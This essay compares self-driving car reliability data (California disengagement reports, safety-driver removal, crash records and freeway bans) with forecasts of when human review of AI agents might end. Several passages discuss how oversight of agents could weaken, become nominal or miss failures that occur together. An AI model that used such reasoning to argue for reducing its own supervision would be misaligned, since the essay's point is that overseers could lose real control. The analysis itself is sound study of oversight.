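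The bottleneck also gives companies a strong reason to automate the last 1%. A reviewer who delays 99 hours' worth of machine work costs a company far more than one hour's pay, so the company would gain more from eliminating the reviewer's job than any other that remains. Patel's argument therefore supports the changed-role forecast only where the last part of the job is very hard to automate.

The labour saved also depends on whether the last 1% can wait for a person. A safety driver who takes over for one minute in every 100 still has to sit in the car for all 100, so the company saves no labour. An agent that can pause and ask a question, like a car that can make a safe stop, needs much less of a person's time than one that someone has to watch.

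Some of the human work may move to the start of the job. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, quotes Karpathy as saying that "you can't outsource your understanding" and that he felt he was becoming a bottleneck in knowing what to build and why. But choosing a task is different from reviewing the result, so people could still have a role in setting goals after review has ended.

People could also keep a role in name only. Cotra described a future in which people are chief executives "on paper" but have to let AI make every decision, because all their competitors do. Narayanan thought the world was heading that way gradually, over decades, though he was not sure this was a safety risk. A person who can't overrule an agent without falling behind competitors provides little protection against its mistakes.

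### Where the three forecasts part

The forecasts differ on five points. Some entries below are inferences from the arguments. Mowshowitz, for example, did not discuss how well reviewers catch failures.

| Disputed point | Slow forecast | Fast forecast | Changed-role forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| How quickly does each nine come? | Each takes about as much work as the last, so several more nines take years. | Each takes less time than the last, because AI speeds up research and tests catch errors. | The pace affects how many people a company needs, but unfamiliar cases never run out. |
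| Is the removal of people final? | Yes, but only after about a decade. | Yes, and much sooner than for cars. | No. People move from watching every step to answering requests and checking samples. |
| How much human labour remains? | A lot for important work until agents are dependable, then little. | Very little within a few years. | A small share for each agent. The total depends on how many agents there are. |
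| Do reviewers catch failures? | Well enough to be worth keeping. | Automatic checks soon catch more, so reviewers add little. | They do when they take an active part or the agent asks for help, but less reliably when they only watch. |
| How far do agents' tasks resemble driving? | Closely, where one mistake can do great harm. | Only slightly, because agents can test, retry or undo much of their work. | Closely in one respect: both keep producing situations that need human judgement. |

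The slow and fast forecasts both assume that people will stop reviewing agents once the agents are reliable enough, so measuring how fast agents improve could help decide between them. Those measurements can't settle the changed-role forecast, which depends on what companies do with their staff once constant supervision stops. If reviewers turn out to miss most rare failures, companies might stop paying for review before agents are dependable, even if the slow forecast is right that reliability improves slowly.

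## What the disengagement record shows about the pace of improvement

Outsiders can't check Karpathy's recollection that Tesla gained two or three nines in about five years, because Tesla has reported almost no disengagement data. California requires reports only for systems at Level 3 or above on the SAE automation scale, and Tesla's Full Self-Driving software is Level 2, which means the driver must supervise constantly. For 2019, Tesla reported one 12-mile trip around its headquarters with no disengagements, according to Claims Journal. Waymo and its predecessor at Google have reported since the rule began, and their figures are the best public substitute.

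### The reporting rule

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* required each company to submit an annual report by 1 January, covering the year from December to November. The report had to include the miles each car had driven in autonomous mode every month and, for each disengagement, the type of road, the cause in plain language, and whether the software or a person had started the handover.

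California did not require companies to report simulations, tests on private roads or anything they did in other states. Waymo opened its first driverless service in Arizona, which had no such disclosure rule, so the California figures never included that driving.

The rule also exempted deployed cars, so a company's driving dropped out of the record once the company was confident enough to run it as a business. Test mileage in California fell from about 9.1 million miles in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, according to the state DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), even though Waymo's public service was growing quickly. Part of the fall came from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, which had driven about 2.6 million of the 2023 miles before California suspended its permits.

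### Waymo's miles per disengagement

The usual way to read the reports is to divide miles by disengagements. A tenfold rise in the result is one nine.

| Year to November | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 424,000 | 341 | about 1,240 |
| 2016 | 636,000 | 124 | about 5,130 |
| 2017 | 352,000 | 63 | 5,595 |
| 2018 | 1.2 million | about 110 | 11,017 |
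| 2019 | 1.45 million | 110 | 13,219 |
| 2020 | 628,839 | 21 | 29,945 |
| 2021 | 2.3 million | 292 | about 7,900 |
| 2023 | 3.67 million | 212 | 17,311 |
| 2025 | 3.35 million | 174 | 19,234 |

The first row covers about 14 months because a company's first report ran from the date of its permit. The rates for 2017 and 2018 come from Waymo (2019), and those for 2019 and 2020 from Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*. The 2023 row comes from The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) and counts only miles with a safety driver. The 2025 row comes from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. The table has no rows for 2022 and 2024, but Consumer Watchdog says Waymo did better in 2025 than in 2024, so the 2024 figure must have been below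 19,234.

Published disengagement rates for 2021 differ. Hawkins's *Fewer robot cars are driving more miles in California* reports 292 disengagements, or 0.126 per 1,000 miles, but wrongly converts this to one every 7,200 miles. The correct figure is about one every 7,900 miles, which matches the total mileage divided by 292 and is consistent with the rounded figure of 8,000 in IDTechEx's *California DMV Disengagement Stats Are In* (2022).

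Up to 2020, the figures look like steady progress. Waymo went from about 1,240 miles per disengagement to 29,945 in five years, a 24-fold improvement. The base-10 logarithm of 24 is about 1.4, so Waymo gained 1.4 nines, or one every 3.6 years. Karpathy's recollection implies one every 1.7 to 2.5 years. In the earlier example, an agent needs four more nines before a company stops reviewing its work. That would take more than 14 years at Waymo's pace, compared with 6.7 to 10 years at the pace Karpathy recalls.

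The answer changes a great deal with the choice of dates:

| Period | Improvement | Nines gained | Years per nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2016 | 4.1 times | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| 2015–2020 | 24 times | 1.38 | 3.6 |
| 2016–2020 | 5.8 times | 0.77 | 5.2 |
| 2015–2025 | 15.5 times | 1.19 | 8.4 |
| 2021–2025 | 2.4 times | 0.39 | 10 |
| 2023–2025 | 1.1 times | 0.05 | 44 |

Almost half the progress before 2020 came in the first year. Measuring from 2016 gives 5.2 years per nine, and measuring over the whole decade gives 8.4. The last row is absurd as a forecast, but it uses the same method as the others.

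The 2020 figure is also uncertain because it is based on only 21 disengagements. If these happened independently, the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from one disengagement in 20,000 miles to one in 48,000. That range alone would put the 2015–2020 pace between 3.1 and 4.2 years per nine.

IDTechEx, a market research firm, found a similar pace across the industry. The three best robotaxi companies more than doubled their miles per disengagement every year from 2015 until 2021, when the improvement slowed to a factor of 1.5. At a doubling every year, adding a nine of reliability, which means a tenfold improvement, takes about 3.3 years. But IDTechEx chose the best three companies again each year, which makes the trend look better than any one company's progress. Two of the three in 2021, AutoX and DiDi, had only one disengagement each, in about 50,000 and 41,000 miles respectively.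 A second disengagement would have halved either company's result, as IDTechEx pointed out in AutoX's case.

### The fall in 2021

In 2021 Waymo's miles per disengagement fell by almost three-quarters, a loss of more than half a nine. Waymo told Hawkins that it had more disengagements because it had introduced a new vehicle, the electric Jaguar I-Pace. The driving system changed along with the car. Waymo (2022) describes a year of integrating its fifth-generation system, including new sensors and computers, on the I-Pace.

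Waymo also moved much of its testing into the middle of San Francisco. It describes heavy traffic on Masonic Avenue, as well as pedestrians and road closures on Valencia Street on a Saturday night. A car there often has to squeeze between a double-parked truck and an oncoming car, so a fixed rule such as always keeping 40 centimetres from other objects would not work.

IDTechEx attributed the fall to the city. The consultant Brad Templeton thought both changes might have contributed, and pointed out in 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* that nobody could separate their effects because Waymo had made them together. Cruise's results suggest that the city does not fully explain the fall. Cruise had tested in San Francisco from the start, and its cars drove about 42,000 miles per disengagement that same year, although it may have counted disengagements differently.

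Waymo had described this pattern two years earlier, when it published its 2018 results. It said that disengagements would occur as it entered new territory or gave its cars new skills, and that these were "actually a good thing" because they exposed problems that engineers could solve. Regulators do not seem to have taken the fall as a bad sign either. In early 2022 the state's Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo to charge passengers in San Francisco, with a safety driver still at the wheel.

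Waymo kept making the car's task harder, and in 2021 it did so faster than the software improved. The years-per-nine calculation wrongly assumes that the task stayed the same. Agents' measured failure rates can also rise even as the agents improve, if people give them longer and messier jobs as soon as they can handle the current ones.

### Cruise, Zoox and Nuro

Other companies' results are even less regular.

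| Company and year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2019 | 831,040 | 68 | 12,221 |
| Cruise, 2020 | 770,049 | 27 | 28,520 |
| Zoox, 2020 | 102,521 | 63 | 1,627 |
| Zoox, 2023 | 710,409 | 4 | 177,602 |
| Zoox, 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro, 2020 | 55,370 | 11 | 5,034 |
| Nuro, 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |
| Nuro, 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

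Cruise more than doubled its score in a year and nearly matched Waymo's. (The 2019 mileage and count are from Hawkins, in *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*.) For 2023 it reported no disengagements over about 2.6 million miles, which would have made it the best company in the state on this measure, even though California suspended its permits that year.

Amazon's Zoox gained two nines between 2020 and 2023, then lost almost half of one by 2025. Some of the fall may be chance, since the 2023 figure depends on four events. From 2020 to 2025, Zoox averaged 3.2 years per nine, close to Waymo's 3.6, but its average from 2020 to 2023 was 1.5.

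Nuro's cars drove 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 but 646 in 2025, when they had more than twice as many disengagements in fewer miles. Both figures were worse than Nuro's 2020 figure. Consumer Watchdog calls the testing unsuccessful and uses the figures to argue against a ballot measure backed by Uber, Nuro's partner. Nuro's software may have got worse, but in 2025 the company was also preparing a new robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid. The new vehicle may have lowered Nuro's figure, as a new vehicle had lowered Waymo's in 2021.

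Apple reported the largest jump. According to Claims Journal, its cars went from about one mile per disengagement in 2018 to about 118 in 2019, while the company cut its testing. That is roughly a hundredfold gain in a year, more than Waymo gained in a decade. Apple's figure was then about 145 miles in 2020, 20 in 2021 and 142 in 2023. Driving ability is unlikely to improve that much in a year and then stop improving, so a change in what Apple tested or counted better explains much of the jump.

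### What counts as a disengagement

Much of the trouble comes from the word "required" in the old rule. A takeover counted if safe operation required it, and companies could decide whether it had. Suppose a safety driver brakes because a cyclist wobbles, and a simulation later shows that the car would have slowed down in time. Some companies might report the event and others might leave it out, as The Robot Report explains. Even the DMV described the rule much more broadly than its text when replacing it in 2026, saying that it had covered any deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones.

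Templeton suspected that companies reporting more than about 2,000 miles per disengagement were trying to count only events that affected safety. If he was right, a company could exceed that figure by changing which disengagements it counted.

Safety drivers also differ in how cautious they are. Companies train them to take over whenever they feel uneasy, so many takeovers are unnecessary. A plain count of disengagements gives every takeover the same weight, whatever would have happened without it. *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (Templeton, Robohub, 2019) lists what replaying a takeover in simulation might reveal. The driver may have worried about nothing, or another motorist may have caused the problem. The car may have been about to do something undesirable but harmless, such as drifting out of its lane on an empty road. Only some replays end in a collision, and those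 range from a scrape to a death.

The software initiates other disengagements. It constantly checks itself for faults, and most warnings are harmless, but during testing a company may set the car to hand over control at the first sign of trouble. The company can then reduce its disengagements by making the software hand over control less readily, which may or may not make the car safer.

Google's first report illustrates how much the definition matters. Safety drivers started 69 of the 341 disengagements, and engineers concluded that 13 of those would probably have ended in a crash if the driver had not taken over, according to Automotive Fleet. Over the same miles, the cars therefore had one disengagement every 1,240 miles and one takeover that probably prevented a crash every 33,000 miles. The second figure is 26 times the first, a difference of 1.4 nines, which is the same size as Waymo's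 entire gain from 2015 to 2020.

The share of disengagements started by the software also fell. The software started the other 272 disengagements in the first report, or one every 1,560 miles. In 2023, according to The Robot Report's figures, the software started 21, or one every 175,000 miles, and safety drivers started 191, or one every 19,200 miles. Over those eight years, software handovers became about 110 times rarer, while driver takeovers became only three times rarer. At those rates, each additional nine of reliability, meaning a tenfold reduction, takes about four years for software handovers and about 16 years for driver takeovers.

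One possible reason is that engineers find it easier to remove faults that a car can detect in itself than mistakes that only a person notices. Another is that safety drivers stay almost as cautious even as the car improves, especially when the company keeps sending them to harder streets. The reports don't show which explanation is right. This matters for agents because a steady rate of corrections by human reviewers could mean either that the agent still makes mistakes or that the reviewers are hard to satisfy.

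The type of road also affects the count. In 2016, 112 of Waymo's 124 disengagements happened on ordinary streets and none on interstates or freeways, according to Electronic Design's *California releases report on Waymo autonomous-vehicle disengagements*. A company could have raised its average miles between disengagements simply by driving more on freeways.

Finally, a car can crash without disengaging. Consumer Watchdog's *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* found two months in which Cruise reported more crashes than disengagements. A safety driver can't prevent another motorist from rear-ending the car, and a fall in disengagements would not reveal such crashes.

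### Objections from the companies and the DMV

The companies that did best on this measure have been among its harshest critics. In January 2020, Kyle Vogt, who founded Cruise, called the idea that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use "a myth". After the 2020 results, Waymo said that its tests covered different vehicles, software and environments, so one year's rate "simply can't be predictive of real world performance" (quoted by Crowe).

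Chris Urmson, then head of Aurora and formerly of Google's self-driving team, was more worried about the effect on safety drivers. He told Claims Journal that if the public judges a company by its disengagement rate, its drivers feel pressure and may hesitate to take over. That hesitation lowers the published rate but makes testing more dangerous. Templeton agreed that a good measure should never penalise a company for telling its drivers to disengage whenever anything looks frightening.

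These objections are sound, but the companies have not applied them consistently. Waymo announced a 50% cut in its disengagement rate for 2018 and said that a lower rate showed its cars were getting better. A year after Vogt's criticism, Cruise advertised a tenfold improvement based on three months with no reportable disengagements. Jim McPherson, a transport lawyer, told Claims Journal that some of the complaints were valid but others seemed disingenuous because the companies could have explained each disengagement more fully.

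When the California DMV released the 2023 disengagement reports, it warned readers not to use them to compare companies or to "reach broad conclusions on technological capabilities" (*Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles*). It repeated the warning about comparisons in 2025 and 2026. Comparing a company with its own past avoids some of the problem, since the company may at least count disengagements the same way from year to year. But the warning about broad conclusions still applies, because an estimate of how long it takes to add a nine of reliability is a broad conclusion.

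### The measures that replaced it

California's DMV has dropped disengagement reports under new rules that received final approval on 28 April 2026. It did so because the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The annual series therefore ends with the year to November 2025.

The new reporting duties began in stages. The California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) set 26 August 2026 as the start of monthly reports, 120 days after the rules took effect, and 30 September as the deadline for the first quarterly ones. Companies now report several things instead of one:

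| Measure | What a company reports | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably, if a person takes over in response | Testing with a safety driver, and deployed Level 3 cars |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car that gets stuck and needs someone to move it | Driverless testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | A sharp loss of speed on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | All testing |
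| Miles | Distance driven | All testing and deployment |

They also submit crash reports, and since July 2026 they have had to forward any police notice of an alleged traffic violation by one of their cars.

The system-failure measure is the closest replacement for a disengagement. It closes one gap, because the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies to report every such failure, regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened. But it creates another, because a company must now decide whether a takeover was a response to a malfunction or a precaution, and it can leave out precautions. Companies may not all call it a malfunction when a car misjudges a pedestrian while all its parts work as designed. Companies had lobbied for the narrower measure, arguing that the old one sent the DMV too many reports of routine events.

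They also have a stronger reason to keep the number low, because an application to test without a safety driver must now list every system failure from the previous year and fully describe its causes.

Identifying hard braking takes less judgement. Braking counts as hard if the car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed (about 7 mph) while slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared, roughly half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second. Companies can apply this test consistently to their own logs. But the 35 mph threshold excludes many city streets, including some of the places where Waymo had most to learn, and a car may brake hard for a good reason.

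The largest improvement is that some of the reports cover deployed service. Each time a car is immobilised during driverless testing, the company must also record how long it was stopped, whether a remote assistant tried to move it and who finally moved it. Within a few years, these reports could show how often driverless cars get stuck per mile and whether that rate falls steadily. That would be a better test of the march of nines than disengagements, though it would measure only failures that leave a car stopped.

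### Work and calendar time

The reports give dates and miles but not effort, so even a perfect count of failures would not show whether Karpathy is right that each nine takes the same amount of work. Nobody outside Waymo knows how many engineers worked on the 2018 software or how much computing they used. A steady 3.6 years per nine would support his claim only if Waymo's effort stayed level between 2015 and 2020. If its effort grew, that pace would mean that each nine took more work than the last.

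Companies had to disclose only one part of their effort, the miles they drove. Those miles allow a rough check on the long-tail argument that each additional nine of reliability takes about ten times as many miles as the one before. From the start of its first reporting period to the end of the 2020 reporting year, Waymo drove about 4.7 million test miles in California, 11 times the distance in its first report, and its disengagement rate fell 24-fold. That is slightly better than the argument implies, but the California miles were only a small part of what the engineers learned from. By the end of 2018, Waymo's cars had driven more than 10 million miles on roads across the country and over 7 billion in simulation.

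After 2019, even this loose relationship no longer holds. Waymo gained its first nine, a roughly tenfold improvement, in the four years to 2019, going from about 1,240 miles per disengagement to 13,219. A second nine would have meant about 132,000 miles, but after six more years and at least 9 million more test miles, Waymo had reached 19,234.

The disengagement rate probably stopped tracking the software, because in those same years Waymo opened driverless services to the public in several large cities. A company uses safety drivers mainly where it isn't yet ready to do without them, so the easy miles leave the record and the hard ones stay. The rate can then remain flat however much the cars improve, so a flat rate doesn't show that the second nine of reliability takes vastly more work than the first. A company that has people review only its agents' hardest work would see the same effect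 in its own records.

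## When the safety driver was removed and what followed

The date a company removes its safety drivers is clearer evidence than its disengagement rate, because it shows how long the company thought it needed a person in the car.

### How long each company took

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). *Waymo*, a compilation of technical details and milestones, dates the project's first fully driverless ride on public roads to 2015, in Austin. The company opened a commercial taxi service in Phoenix in 2018 with safety drivers at the wheel, and began driverless rides there in 2020, five years after the Austin ride.

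| Company | Work began | Driverless rides for the public | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2009 | 2020, Phoenix | 11 |
| Cruise | 2013 | 2022, San Francisco | 9 |
| Zoox | 2014 | 2025, Las Vegas | 11 |
| Tesla | 2016 | 2026, Austin | 10 |
| Nuro, with Uber | 2016 | expected in early 2027 | about 11 |

Cruise, Zoox and Nuro each began work in the year they were founded. For Tesla, the table uses the year it started selling cars with hardware it said was enough for full self-driving. The periods are somewhat longer than the time spent with safety drivers, because a new company has to build a test car before anyone can supervise it.

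By this count, later entrants saved at most two years, although they could buy better sensors and computers and use AI methods that did not exist in 2009. Nuro's figure partly reflects its decision to spend its early years on small delivery vehicles. The table leaves out companies that gave up, such as Apple and Uber's own self-driving unit, so a typical entrant did worse than these five. Cruise was the fastest of the five and the only one whose driverless permits California has suspended.

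The periods are much shorter when counted from the launch of a particular service or vehicle. Tesla started its Austin robotaxi service in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced in January 2026 that it was removing the monitors. The whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without them about seven months later, or about 14 months after the service started. The Chinese technology site IT之家 attributes that finding to the creator of a website that tracks the cars, not to Tesla (*数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行*, 2026).

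Nuro and Uber announced on 24 November 2026 that they had begun driverless tests in the San Francisco Bay Area, after about a year of supervised runs in their new Lucid electric SUV. Nuro's disengagement rate had tripled a year earlier. According to GeekRadar's *Uber's Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver's seat empty* (2026), employees will ride first, and the companies have moved the public launch from late 2026 to the first quarter of 2027. Their cars in Houston still have safety operators.

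It took about a decade to develop a system that could drive alone, and about one or two years to clear it for a new service or vehicle. Which period applies to AI agents depends on how good they already are. Patel compares a new field to a new city, which suggests the shorter period, but only if today's agents are already comparable to a car that can drive alone.

### What a clean record proves

A company that wants to remove its safety drivers has to show that failures are rare. If a car fails *r* times per mile on average and failures happen independently, the chance that it drives *n* miles without one is about e^(−*rn*). That chance is 5% when *rn* is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996). After *n* miles without a failure, the company can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n* per mile.

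By this rule, California's minimum of 50,000 test miles is weak evidence of reliability, because a car that completed them all without a failure might still fail once every 17,000 miles.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same reasoning to road deaths. The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by the same hundred cars.

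Less serious crashes are more common, so a company can show sooner that it has fewer of them. The human rates in the first three rows are those that Waymo uses for the cities where it operates:

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash in which an airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
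| Death (national rate) | 0.0109 | 275 million |

These distances assume no failures. A single failure raises the upper limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the fleet has to drive over 50% farther to reach the same limit.

Test miles with a safety driver are weaker evidence of the car's safety than the table suggests, because the driver prevents some crashes. Engineers can replay takeovers in simulation to estimate what the car would have done alone, but they can observe this directly only after the driver is removed. A company therefore has to decide whether to remove its safety drivers before it has the best evidence of how the car performs without them. Waymo bases this decision on a safety case, a structured argument that combines several kinds of tests with expert judgement, and later checks the decision against its crash statistics.

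The same rule applies to agents. An agent that completes 300 tasks without a failure has shown, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 99%. Showing 99.9% takes 3,000 tasks, and 99.999% takes 300,000. An AI company can run thousands of copies at once on test systems where mistakes harm nobody, so it can collect this evidence far faster than a car company, and before it stops reviewing real work.

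Checking whether each task succeeded takes the most time. If a person needs ten minutes to check one result, 3,000 results take 500 hours and 300,000 take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Automatic checks take much less time, but the result can be no more trustworthy than the checks. The test tasks must also resemble the real ones, and a new model may require new evidence.

### Waymo's crash record

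In its February 2026 letter to Senator Markey, Waymo cited 127 million driverless miles and 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. The company's newer figures, which cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026, show 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, 82% fewer that caused any injury, and 93% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

To get these numbers, Waymo counts every relevant crash it had to report to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. It compares these with police-reported crashes in the same counties. It adjusts the human rate to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. For crashes with any injury, it raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police. It makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag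 deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

The serious-injury figure comes from very few crashes. Waymo says it had 55 fewer than human drivers would have had, which implies about three instead of 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Even an 85% reduction would be a large improvement over human drivers. The reported reductions amount to about 1.3 nines for serious injuries and 0.75 for injuries of any kind.

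Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, so its table can't be used to answer RAND's question. Its total mileage is just short of the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but that distance would be enough only if no one had died in any of the crashes. Such questions are easier to study now that Waymo drives more than four million miles a week. At that rate, it covers 275 million miles in about 16 months, compared with 12.5 years for RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars.

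*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, found a smaller benefit. Driverless-car companies have to report even light scrapes, which many people never report. The researchers therefore read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They found that 22% of the crashes definitely or possibly met that standard. On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles, over roughly 50 million driverless miles.

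The 68% figure covers many crashes that hurt nobody, so it does not contradict Waymo's 95%. The results for San Francisco are harder to reconcile. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the IIHS researchers found a crash rate 35% lower there, compared with 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles. In Waymo's data, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes of any city, at 90%. The two analyses cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo's adjustment for dense districts may account for some of the gap.

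Many of the crashes that remain are hard for Waymo to prevent. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025 and thought the one most clearly Waymo's fault was caused by a wheel coming off, which a safety driver might not have prevented either.

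Critics mostly object to how narrow the evidence is. The Chinese outlet 快科技, in *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), lists several limits of the IIHS comparison:

- Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.
- Almost half of Waymo's miles were driven empty, so there were fewer people in the cars to injure.
- In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, though it had driven too few miles there for a firm conclusion.

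However, empty cars can't explain the 93% fall in pedestrian injuries. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies says insurers need other data, on the frequency, severity, cause and repair cost of losses, before they can price automated miles differently.

Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, the limit that has mattered most in practice. Its statistics are strong evidence about how well its cars drive on city streets in a few warm cities, but they don't show how well the cars drive anywhere else.

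### The dispute over gradual paths

Waymo has also argued that no amount of supervised driving can replace having the car drive alone. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* called improving a driver-assistance system until it needs no driver "a false summit". Waymo said a system matures only when it is solely responsible for the driving, because people and simulations may unconsciously smooth over situations that the car would otherwise have to face. For example, if a driver always takes over before an awkward junction, there is no record of what the car would have done there.

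Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reads the post as a rebuke to Tesla, though it doesn't name the company. Tesla trains its software on data from customers' cars, whose drivers remain legally responsible.

Tesla's strategy suggests an argument for the gradual path. Its customers buy the cars and supervise them without pay, so Tesla can collect data from far more places than a company that has to employ safety drivers. If most of the remaining failures come from rare situations, a fleet that encounters more of them should have an advantage. Tesla also uses an end-to-end system, a single neural network that turns raw sensor data into steering commands. Axios reports that Tesla and two other companies using this approach, Wayve and Waabi, say their systems can reason like humans. If they are right, a car could handle situations that neither it nor its engineers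 had encountered.

Tesla has since provided some evidence that this approach can work. On 3 September 2026, it announced that its robotaxis had driven more than a million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). The same day, it put dozens of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or brake pedal, on the streets of Austin (San Angelo LIVE!, 2026, *Tesla Launches Steering Wheel-Free Cybercabs in Austin*). Less than three weeks later, Lambert (2026) counted only eight Tesla robotaxis active in Austin over the previous seven days, in *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles*.

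A million miles is too few to judge safety. Even with no serious-injury crashes over that distance, the 3/*n* rule would exclude only rates above three per million miles, about 14 times the human rate in Waymo's cities. Waymo also has an interest in the argument because, as Axios points out, the standards it recommends favour a company with a long head start. Axios adds that rapid advances in AI could still open a faster route.

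Coding agents have followed something like Tesla's path, since they grew out of assistants that suggested a few lines for a programmer to accept or reject. Waymo's warning therefore applies to them in one respect, which is that reviewers may compensate for an agent's weaknesses without noticing, for instance by rewording an unclear request or correcting a line before it causes trouble. If they do, the agent's success rate is higher with a reviewer than without one. A software company can measure the difference by letting the agent work unattended on tasks whose results it can throw away, which no car company can do on a public road.

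### Cruise's suspension

A company can lose permission to operate without safety drivers. In 2023 Cruise had 400 cars in San Francisco and another 200 in Texas and Arizona, according to strangecosmos's *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*. On 2 October that year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car's software then attempted a safe stop by pulling over, and dragged her about 20 feet underneath the car.

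About three weeks later, California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. The DMV said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Better software alone might therefore not have prevented the suspension. Cruise could still test with safety drivers in California. It soon halted driverless operations everywhere, and when it resumed testing in other states in 2024, it put people back behind the wheel. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, before Cruise had restarted a driverless service.

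### Waymo on the freeways

Waymo's experience on freeways is a better guide to how supervision might return, because the company has the strongest safety record. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, five years after it began driverless rides in Phoenix. By November 2026 it had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

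The first interruption came after six months, when Waymo cars drove into active freeway construction zones on 18 May 2026. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, reports that Waymo stopped its freeway rides and filed a software recall with NHTSA covering 3,871 vehicles. Waymo resumed the rides in late July.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, starting on 11 November. It called their freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the cars had repeatedly entered places where people were working, despite an earlier restriction and the corrective measures that followed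 the incidents in May.

Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets while it reviewed how its cars performed there. It said the incidents on US 101 caused no collisions or injuries. The order has no end date. Before it can be lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Waymo offered freeway rides for only about nine and a half of the 12 months after the public opening.

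Crash statistics would not have revealed this problem, even if Waymo's benchmark had included freeways, because the cars didn't hit anyone. The DMV acted on the danger to road workers without waiting for a crash. AI agents also make mistakes that do no harm the first time, such as deleting files that happen to have a backup. A company that counts only damage could miss these mistakes.

The Burlingame incident also shows a weakness in the 3/*n* rule, which assumes that failures are independent. Three cars running the same software made the same mistake at the same closure. Copies of an AI agent also tend to fail together, so a thousand error-free results on similar tasks may be much weaker evidence of reliability than a thousand on varied tasks.

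The ban is also relevant to the "false summit" argument. By the time it took effect, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a safety driver, mostly on city streets, where construction zones are a familiar hazard. That experience did not prepare them well enough for construction zones on freeways. A system may need to drive without a safety driver to mature, but it seems to mature separately for each kind of road.

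### Lifting review one domain at a time

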